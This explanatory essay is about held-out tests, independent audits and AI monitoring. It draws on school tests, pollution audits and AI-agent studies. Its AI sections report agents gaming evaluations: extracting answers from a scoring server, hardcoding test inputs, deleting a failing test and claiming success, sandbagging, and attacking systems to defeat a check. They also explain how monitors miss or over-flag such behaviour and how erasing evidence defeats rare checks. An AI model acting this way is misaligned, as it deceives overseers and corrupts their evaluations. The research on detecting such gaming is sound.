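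Held-out measures give less protection against misleading scores when people chase small improvements. Nearly 2,000 people entered a Kaggle competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team leading the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports large differences between public and private scores in other competitions.

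Inflated top scores are a particular worry when a small test is used heavily. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition for AI, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 independent systems each had a true score of 50%, the best would score about 69% by luck alone. Real entries resemble one another, so the actual inflation was probably much smaller, but the organisers recognised the risk.

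Held-out tests may also lose their validity faster when AI agents use them, because agents can make far more attempts than people. In *What Fits*, agents that could see results on individual validation items and were told to push the score aggressively found strategies that did not work without that access. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that leading language models tailor programs to an exposed test even when nobody suggests it. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposes judging an AI benchmark by how well its ranking predicts the ranking in new settings, though he accepts that there is too little evidence so far to confirm that current rankings fail this test. The reassuring studies of ImageNet and Kaggle mostly describe human researchers, so a principal who lets agents submit thousands of times shouldn't rely on them.

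### Blind prediction in biology

A principal can keep a held-out measure from wearing out by using each question only once, if there is a steady supply of new ones. Biologists have had such a supply since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape by experiment can take years. Laboratories that have just found a shape, or expect to find it soon, give the organisers the protein's sequence and keep the shape secret. Teams then have days or weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental shape without knowing which team made which.

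The main score runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted shape over the real one and calculates the share of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of these four shares, so shares of 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% give a score of 70. The measure existed long before anyone could score well on it, and nobody can look up the answers.

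In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92, which many biologists consider comparable to experiment. The result was so much better than anyone else's that some of those involved wondered whether DeepMind had found a way to cheat. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave the team a protein whose shape his own laboratory had failed to work out for about ten years. Nobody knew the shape, so the answer could not have leaked. AlphaFold's prediction let his laboratory make sense of its old experimental data.

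CASP is convincing because its held-out measure directly tests how well people can predict the shapes of proteins, which is very close to its goal. The test still covers only proteins that laboratories can study by experiment, and a good score doesn't show that a prediction will help anyone design a drug. Few fields have such a regular supply of hard questions that will soon be answered.

### Audit tests in schools

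Schools can check their official test results by giving pupils a second test, which the American education researcher Daniel Koretz calls an audit test. It covers much the same skills as the official test, but schools gain nothing by raising the score. In 1991 he and his colleagues reported on a large school district that had replaced its official test. Third-graders' mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test was introduced, then recovered over the next four years. The researchers also gave some pupils the old test, and these pupils scored about half a year lower than earlier pupils had when it was the official test. Teachers had shifted their effort to the new test, and about half a year of each official score seems to have come from preparation for that particular test.

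In a starker example, Kentucky introduced a test in the early 1990s with rewards and penalties for schools. Fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, a very large gain. Their scores on a national test with no consequences for schools did not rise. Pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count, but that would lower scores in both years, so it would explain the missing gain only if their effort had also fallen in between.

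Comparisons like these show a gap, but they can't show what pupils would have learned without the official test. A randomised trial in Kenya could show this. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied a programme that rewarded primary school teachers for their pupils' exam results and penalised them for pupils who missed the exams. The trial assigned 50 of 100 rural schools to the programme and used the others as a comparison group, according to the economists' *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (2012).

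Pupils in the programme schools did better on the exams that determined the rewards, but not on other exams. More of them sat the exams, as the penalties encouraged, but no fewer dropped out of school. Teachers did not come to work more often or set more homework, but they held more test preparation sessions. So teachers put their extra effort into the activity that most directly raised the measured scores, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

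The gains also faded after the programme ended, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya*. Lasting knowledge would probably have left some trace in later exams, so those exams served as another held-out measure. These results don't show that the teachers cheated, and practising for an exam may benefit a pupil whose future depends on it. But a government that looked only at the rewarded exams would have paid for an improvement in education that mostly hadn't happened.

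### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which the score of a team of AI agents looked less impressive the further the researchers moved from the original test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents an open problem in AI alignment: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The measure was

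share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

where the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. A method scores 0 if the student only equals its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, which came to 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method scored 0.97.

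Both scores came from an officially held-out test. The agents never had a copy of the answers and had to send their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. They could do this as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. The agents' 0.97 was therefore, in practice, a score on a visible measure, and the best result of a far larger search than the two people could have made.

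The researchers then applied the agents' two leading methods to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on coding.

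Relative to the human results, the best method gained 0.74 on the original task and roughly 0.24 on coding, about 0.5 less. On mathematics, where most of the human-tuned methods scored around 0.2, almost the whole gain carried over. The method therefore worked beyond the original data, but its score of 0.97 on the original task was a poor predictor of its score on coding.

In the last test, which was closest to real use, the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems that Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The method improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so nobody has tested the record-holding 0.97 method in production. The trial was also small, and Wen and colleagues suspect that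 they drew too little information from the stronger model. The result is no evidence that the agents' ideas can work at that scale, and only weak evidence that they can't.

Some of the agents' entries were not solutions to the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others grouped solutions by which AI model had probably written them, since some models made more mistakes. Agents also tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

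Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. None of them had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. A Ladder might have been better at stopping agents from extracting answers, because correcting one prediction usually changes a score by much less than a sensible step size. It would not have stopped an agent from running the code.

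The shortcuts on mathematics and coding, which exploited patterns in the data, also did well on the harder or newer problems that Wen and colleagues had held out. For example, the most common answer tends to be right in one mathematics competition as well as another. New problems can expose an agent that has memorised the old ones, but to expose a shortcut the principal needs a test where the shortcut doesn't work. The researchers therefore let the agents optimise only on the chat task, where they had found fewer shortcuts.

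### Held-out tests for ten alignment failures

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used several kinds of held-out measure. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions, and they submitted trained models instead of answers, so they couldn't extract labels one at a time.

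The visible score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so an agent scored zero if even one benchmark failed to improve, however well it did on the others. The researchers also held out another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. It was closer to the visible ones in some cases than in others. For power-seeking it used new games from the same collection, for hallucination a different dataset, and for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) a setting in which the model uses software tools.

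On all ten problems, the method with the best visible score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, which shows that some of the gain carried over, but not how much. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they no longer counted it as a clean test of those methods. Instead they used Petri, a program in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversation. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every problem, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

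The variety of visible benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement appeared on the others. Many of their methods had simply taught the model to refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

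The Petri results also show how far it was worth improving the visible score. For two problems, Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from different positions in the visible ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Position in the visible ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
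| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Moving from the middle to the top raised the visible score but hardly changed behaviour in the new scenarios. This resembles the curves Gao and colleagues found for reward models, but with only four methods per problem, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

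A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by luck, which causes the same kind of wear as the guessing example. In other cases, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers did not report any of the flagged methods as results.

The checks for side effects were less reassuring. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But with 200 to 300 questions in each test, they could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. The reported methods reduced instruction-following on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and still passed. Anthropic also points out that the methods may have harmed unmeasured abilities, and that Petri is only a proxy for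 behaviour in real use.

A measure can also lose its held-out status when the principal changes the task. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, nearly as much as the 72% closed by the version Anthropic released. But this time the agent was optimising the Petri score, so the result needs another held-out test before anyone treats the two versions of Opus 4.8 as similarly safe.

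### Hidden tests of working software

Software allows another kind of held-out measure, because a program can fail as a whole even when each part works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system's core. Each agent had a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping results and filtering them separately, while a hidden test would require all three in one query. A reference program passed every test, so the tasks were possible.

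Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. On tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest difference between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th-percentile difference grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller differences, and giving agents more time to revise their work did not reliably help.

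Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking. That fits some cases well, such as an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, but instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But a programmer who honestly tries and fails to make the parts work together would also do worse on the hidden tests. The hidden tests may also be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs probably were. The difference is a good warning about the software, because a user would be disappointed either way, but it is a less reliable guide to how often agents take deliberate shortcuts.

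Four of the same researchers later studied what happens to reward hacking when AI agents improve themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that spent eight days rewriting a research agent's code without changing the underlying language model. Each new version worked on a set of tasks using visible scores, and the system kept a rewrite only if it did better on hidden scores. It kept seven of the 99 proposed rewrites.

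They then measured reward hacking on a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics chips, and could see only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to measure how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, an intermediate version in 39% and the final version in 32%. An agent that people had developed over two years also hacked in 39%.

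No grade in the selection process measured reward hacking, so the fall is encouraging, but the numbers are small. The drop from 55% to 32% is nine cases, and the final version beat the human-built agent by only three cases. Some cases are also not fully independent, because they involve the same kernel in different training programs. A drop this large would be fairly unlikely by chance, but it could easily be smaller if the experiment were repeated.

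Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused the fall. The selection process is a plausible cause, because it favoured agents whose work held up on hidden data, and agents that exploit quirks of the visible score tend to do worse on that data. The final version also told its language model, every time it wrote code, that a private test would decide the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. If that instruction made the difference, the lower rate may depend on the model believing that a hidden test exists.

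The agent doing the tasks had no access to the hidden scores, but the system that rewrote the agent received the overall grade of every earlier version, so over 99 attempts it could have fitted its rewrites to those grades. The researchers therefore also compared the agents on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. The final version matched or beat the human-built agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover.

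## Independent verification

A held-out measure protects a principal only if whoever applies it reports the result honestly. An agent that checks its own work, or chooses who does, can make the held-out measure as misleading as the visible one. Setting up an independent check means deciding who does the checking, who picks and pays them, what they may see, how many cases they check, and what happens after a bad finding. A field experiment with factory audits in India changed several of these at once, and its results show how much they matter.

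### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. A private audit firm visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

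Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a full set of samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one for two years.

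| Decision | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A private audit firm | A private audit firm, with engineering colleges rechecking its readings |
| Who picks and pays | The plant | Researchers assigned firms at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund |
| What they see | Readings from visits arranged in advance | The same, but the rechecks came unannounced |
| How many cases | Every plant, with very little oversight of the auditors | Every plant, plus rechecks of a random 20% of readings |
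| What follows inaccurate reports | Possible loss of the certificate, though the regulator hardly reviewed the reports | The same, and in the second year less accurate auditors earned less |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but the colleges found only 19% there. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

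The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more violations at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where 39% of particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator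 saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system produced the results, because every plant in that system had a randomly assigned auditor who was paid centrally, had their work rechecked and, in the second year, was paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even with a few rechecks. If auditors got a higher fee without rechecks, they could still take bribes as well. This argument is persuasive, but the experiment didn't test it.

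Some separate evidence concerns the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. When this pay began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no such jump at the other plants. However, all the auditors in the new system got the incentive at the same time, so another change at that time could have caused the jump. A principal who copies only the cheapest part of the package can't count on getting the full effect.

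According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks in 2012 but did not put them into practice until January 2015.

A checker can depend on the organisation it checks for more than pay. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that METR used AI models to read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text it could process per minute. OpenAI agreed, but an investigator in that position needs the cooperation of the company it is investigating.

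METR also warned that one of its AI readers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. *How good are slop vestigators*, a test of AI models as investigators, reports that OpenAI's models were less likely than others to trace a swarm of agents to a company's internal deployment. A bias towards their own developer or a general reluctance to blame AI companies could explain this equally well, because the models were also less likely to blame Anthropic when the researchers changed the case.

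### Repeating the work

Scientists check findings independently through replication, in which a different team repeats a study with new data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications found one. On average, the effects in the replications were about half as large as in the original studies.

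Many psychologists took this as evidence that the original results owed a lot to luck and selective reporting, an interpretation that fits the implausibly high share of positive results in ordinary psychology papers. Others objected that some replications used different materials or kinds of people, or were too small to detect a real effect.

A calculation shows why the size of a replication matters. Suppose that half of the original findings are true, and that a replication detects a true effect 90% of the time and wrongly reports a false one 5% of the time. After one failed replication, the chance that the finding is true is

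(0.5 × 10%) / (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 95%) ≈ 10%

If the replication would detect a true effect only half the time, the chance is still 34%. Researchers often plan a replication around the size of the original effect, and published effects tend to be too large because journals prefer striking results. Replications may therefore be less likely to detect a true effect than the researchers believe, which would make a failure weaker evidence against the finding.

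The 2015 project is strong evidence that the original papers, taken together, were too optimistic, but much weaker evidence about any one of them. A single failed replication seldom rules an idea out, but Li and colleagues drew on the project's failed replications for Graveyard Bench, where AI agents lose marks for proposing ideas that past evidence has ruled out.

### Reading the record

A failed replication can't show whether the original team was careless, unlucky or dishonest. To find out, a checker needs the record of the work, such as raw data and laboratory notes. For an AI agent, that record is usually a transcript of every command it ran and the output, sometimes with its written reasoning.

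The record can also show that an agent didn't work out its correct answer, which checking the answer alone would miss. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined agents' transcripts on 97 tasks. Versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet reached their answers without doing the work in roughly one run in eight, and a GPT Sol model did so in half. Most often, the agent gave a value that matched the correct answer but appeared nowhere in its programs' output or in anything it had read. The GPT model had skipped the work in 10 of the 21 runs it officially passed, and Opus in 1 of 22.

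How much a checker needs to see depends on the kind of fault. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents doing software and research tasks, and METR tested AI monitors on the transcripts that people had reviewed. Showing the monitors an agent's reasoning did little to help them catch reward hacking, because the hack usually appears in the agent's code. The reasoning helped much more with sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. To get the sandbagging examples, METR had to instruct a model to sandbag, and many of the results were obvious, so real sandbagging may be harder to catch.

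Long transcripts are hard for any checker to review. Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether AI monitors can find the exact commands in which an agent gamed its task. It contains 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine learning research. The typical transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which games the task. In one example, an agent that was supposed to make a language model faster returned meaningless text during the speed test, which raised the measured speed by almost half.

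Each monitor gets an F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of the commands it flags that really are offences, with recall (R), the share of the offences that it flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a transcript contains one offence and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1, about 65%, and six of the eight models scored below 53%. Opus 5 lost points both for missing offences (its average recall was 73%) and for flagging innocent commands.

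Only 41 of the HackBench transcripts contain gaming that agents did on their own. A model made the other 128 by inserting offending commands into transcripts without gaming and changing the later output to match. GPT-5.6 Sol did the first search for the natural cases, so they probably leave out any kind of gaming that it overlooks. Every HackBench transcript contains gaming, so the set can't be used to measure how often a monitor would flag an honest agent.

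Monitors that read one transcript at a time miss failures that only show up across several, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. For example, some of Anthropic's automated researchers gamed their evaluation by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and each submission would look normal on its own.

These studies mostly use tasks that researchers set as tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked at ordinary work instead, in 8,600 coding sessions from a public collection and from Transluce, the AI research organisation that ran the survey. An AI judge looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened checks on their work without permission. In one session, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, then announced that it had converted the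 tests.

The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe weakening of checks in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and zero. The two groups probably differed in their users, tasks and models, and the survey can't show which difference mattered. Zhang designed the judge to avoid false accusations of severe misconduct, so it may have missed some real cases. A principal planning a review needs to know how common serious problems are in everyday use, and the survey still gives a rough idea.

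### Planting shortcuts and known cases

One way to detect gaming without relying on a judge is to plant shortcuts and record when a model uses them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had AI models play text games such as Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a hidden word. They gave each model a set of files to explore, with shortcuts hidden among them. Depending on the game, these included the solution, a bug in the game's code, or the opponent's instructions. A program recorded each time a model used one, so no one had to interpret the model's behaviour.

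Across 21 games, the 12 models took a shortcut in an average of 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate can also vary widely with the type of shortcut. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of the runs where it could, but opened the hidden solution in only 10%.

In further experiments, five models generally took more shortcuts as the games got harder. An explicit ban on hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. In a series of Wordle games, a model that took one shortcut almost always took another, so a checker who finds one case should look closely at the rest of that agent's work.

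The method counts only the shortcuts that the researchers planted. It counts every time a model opens the hidden solution file, even if the model was just looking around. These rules make the verdicts perfectly repeatable, but some of them may be unfair.

Planted cases can also test the checker. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* inserted the correct answer into runs that its detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the answer had no visible source, and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 in which a program had produced it. Anthropic tested an alignment audit on five models, three of which it had made into saboteurs. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three and cleared the two harmless models. With so few models and such overt sabotage, passing this test is a minimum standard for an audit.

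### How many cases to check

Gujarat's colleges rechecked one reading in five. At that rate, a random check has a 20% chance of covering a single reading that an auditor falsified, and an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of covering at least one of ten. Random checks are therefore good at exposing repeated falsification but likely to miss a single serious offence.

Partial checking can also work in AI training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using an automatic checker that checked only the last two digits. As the model learned to satisfy the checker, its reward rose but its answers got worse. When the researchers audited every answer the checker had accepted and used the findings to correct the training, 97.2% of answers were right. When they audited only a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were right. The task was tiny and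 the audits were always correct, so partial auditing may save less work in real training.

AI monitors can read every transcript, which could remove the need for sampling, but they also raise many false alarms. Hall and Thompson tested several on METR's transcripts. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which appears to describe the same study, puts the figure for reward hacking at about 98% and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

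Such a good monitor can produce so many false alarms because most runs are honest. Suppose that agents complete 10,000 runs and game 2% of them, about the rate that Zhang found for each kind of severe misconduct in the public sessions. Of the 200 gamed runs, the monitor catches 98%, or 196. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 honest runs, which is 490. Only 196 of the 686 flags, or 29%, are right. In general,

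share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of runs that are gamed, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. The answer depends heavily on p:

| Runs gamed, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 200 (2%) | 196 | 490 | 29% |
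| 20 (0.2%) | about 20 | 499 | 4% |

As agents cheat less, a larger share of the accusations against them will be false. A review team that switches to more honest models should therefore expect to spend a larger share of its time on false alarms.

The 2% case can be used to estimate staffing. If a person needs half an hour to judge each flagged run, 686 flags take 343 hours, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work. Reviewers would spend about 245 of those hours on honest runs, but the total is still far less than the 5,000 hours needed to review every run. Half an hour is realistic only if the monitor points to the suspicious commands, since a person would need more than ten hours to read a typical HackBench transcript in full. The monitors' mediocre scores on HackBench therefore matter for the budget. Reviewers who find that seven flags in ten are false may also start dismissing the real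 ones, so adding some known cases to their queue would be a useful check on whether they still catch them.

A second monitor could reduce the load. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 192 of the 196 correct flags and only about 25 of the 490 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two AI models would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

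Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet good enough where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. Even for that purpose, the monitor's error rate has to be accurate. In the example, the monitor flags 6.86% of runs, and a principal who knows both c and f can recover the true rate:

p = (6.86% − 5%) / (98% − 5%) = 2%

If the monitor actually flags 6% of honest runs, the same number of flags would mean that agents had gamed only 0.9% of runs. Reviewing a random sample of the flags by hand avoids most of this problem.

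Missed cases are much harder to count. Only 4 of the 9,314 unflagged runs in the example are gamed, so a reviewer who read 300 of them would probably find none. Planting known cases is a more practical way to find out what a monitor misses. The 98% figure may not hold for subtler gaming. METR's collection has only 103 natural cases of reward hacking, and METR found them partly by looking for odd scores and words such as "cheating", so the subtlest cases may be missing. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to assess the logs.

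Investigating a whole incident is harder still. In *How good are slop vestigators*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours, but GPT-6 Astra did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes. A principal who has to explain a serious incident still needs people to check the AI investigators' reports.

### What follows a bad finding

A check changes behaviour only if failing it has consequences. The standard economic argument is that a penalty deters misconduct when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is larger than the gain. If gaming a task earns an agent 10 points and a reliable check covers 5% of runs, the penalty has to be more than 200 points, so taking back the 10 points is far too little.

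*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies this argument to AI. People have limited wealth and can refuse a job with ruinous penalties, but a developer who trains an AI agent can set a penalty of any size. Rare checks can then be enough, as long as the agent can't find out in advance which runs will be checked and can't destroy the evidence. If the agent in the example could erase every trace by giving up 4 points, it would still gain a net 6 points, however large the penalty was.

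Gans and Holden also show that agents that still misbehave respond to stricter checks by hiding it better. A checker can therefore catch a smaller share of offenders even as the checks deter more agents. A principal who finds less misbehaviour after tightening the checks can't tell from that alone whether agents are behaving better or hiding more.

They use the attack on Hugging Face to illustrate the theory. The agents were supposed to break into particular systems and submit a secret string from each as proof. Many had already obtained the strings in unauthorised ways, but they expected a check on how they had done so, and kept attacking other systems to learn how to defeat it. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which meant only getting no credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by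 an OpenAI model, and an agent that gave up would get no credit either, so it had nothing to lose by cheating.

Some credit for stopping and honestly reporting failure would have changed that calculation. The credit would have to be worth less than a real success, or agents would give up on tasks they could do. But the theory assumes that agents weigh gains against penalties, and Gans and Holden accept that a penalty written into training may not change what a model prefers to do.

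Large penalties also require accurate findings. In the example of 10,000 runs, a developer who penalised every flagged run would penalise 490 honest runs and only 196 gamed ones. Training on those penalties could teach the model to avoid whatever makes honest work look suspicious. People should therefore review the flags before they lead to serious consequences.

Someone also has to decide how proven gaming affects the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model can complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts to cheat. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. A principal who chooses the rule after seeing the results can pick almost any answer, so the criterion should specify from the start how gamed runs are scored.

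## Measuring progress over time

A principal can judge one piece of work with a measure that works only once, but tracking a team, a laboratory or a whole field requires a measure that means the same thing for years, even as the work changes and old tests become too easy. The pace of AI research, for example, is hard to measure because AI has outgrown several tests in a few years.

### Tests that become too easy

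METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and a and b are fitted to the model's results. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, so log₂ t = a/b. If a = 6 and b = 1, for example, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes, and the model would complete about 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute ones.

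The curve is hard to place when a model passes almost every task. METR originally had 170 tasks, only 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes (nearly five hours), but the 95% interval ran up to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). METR's test was getting close to *saturated*, which means that the best agents score too well for the test to measure how good they are.

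METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a harder set of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to game. The number of long tasks rose to 31, which lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon to 729 minutes. But METR timed people on only five of those long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Replacing tasks also changed the results for models that had not changed themselves. These are some of the horizons, in minutes:

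| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so progress looked faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

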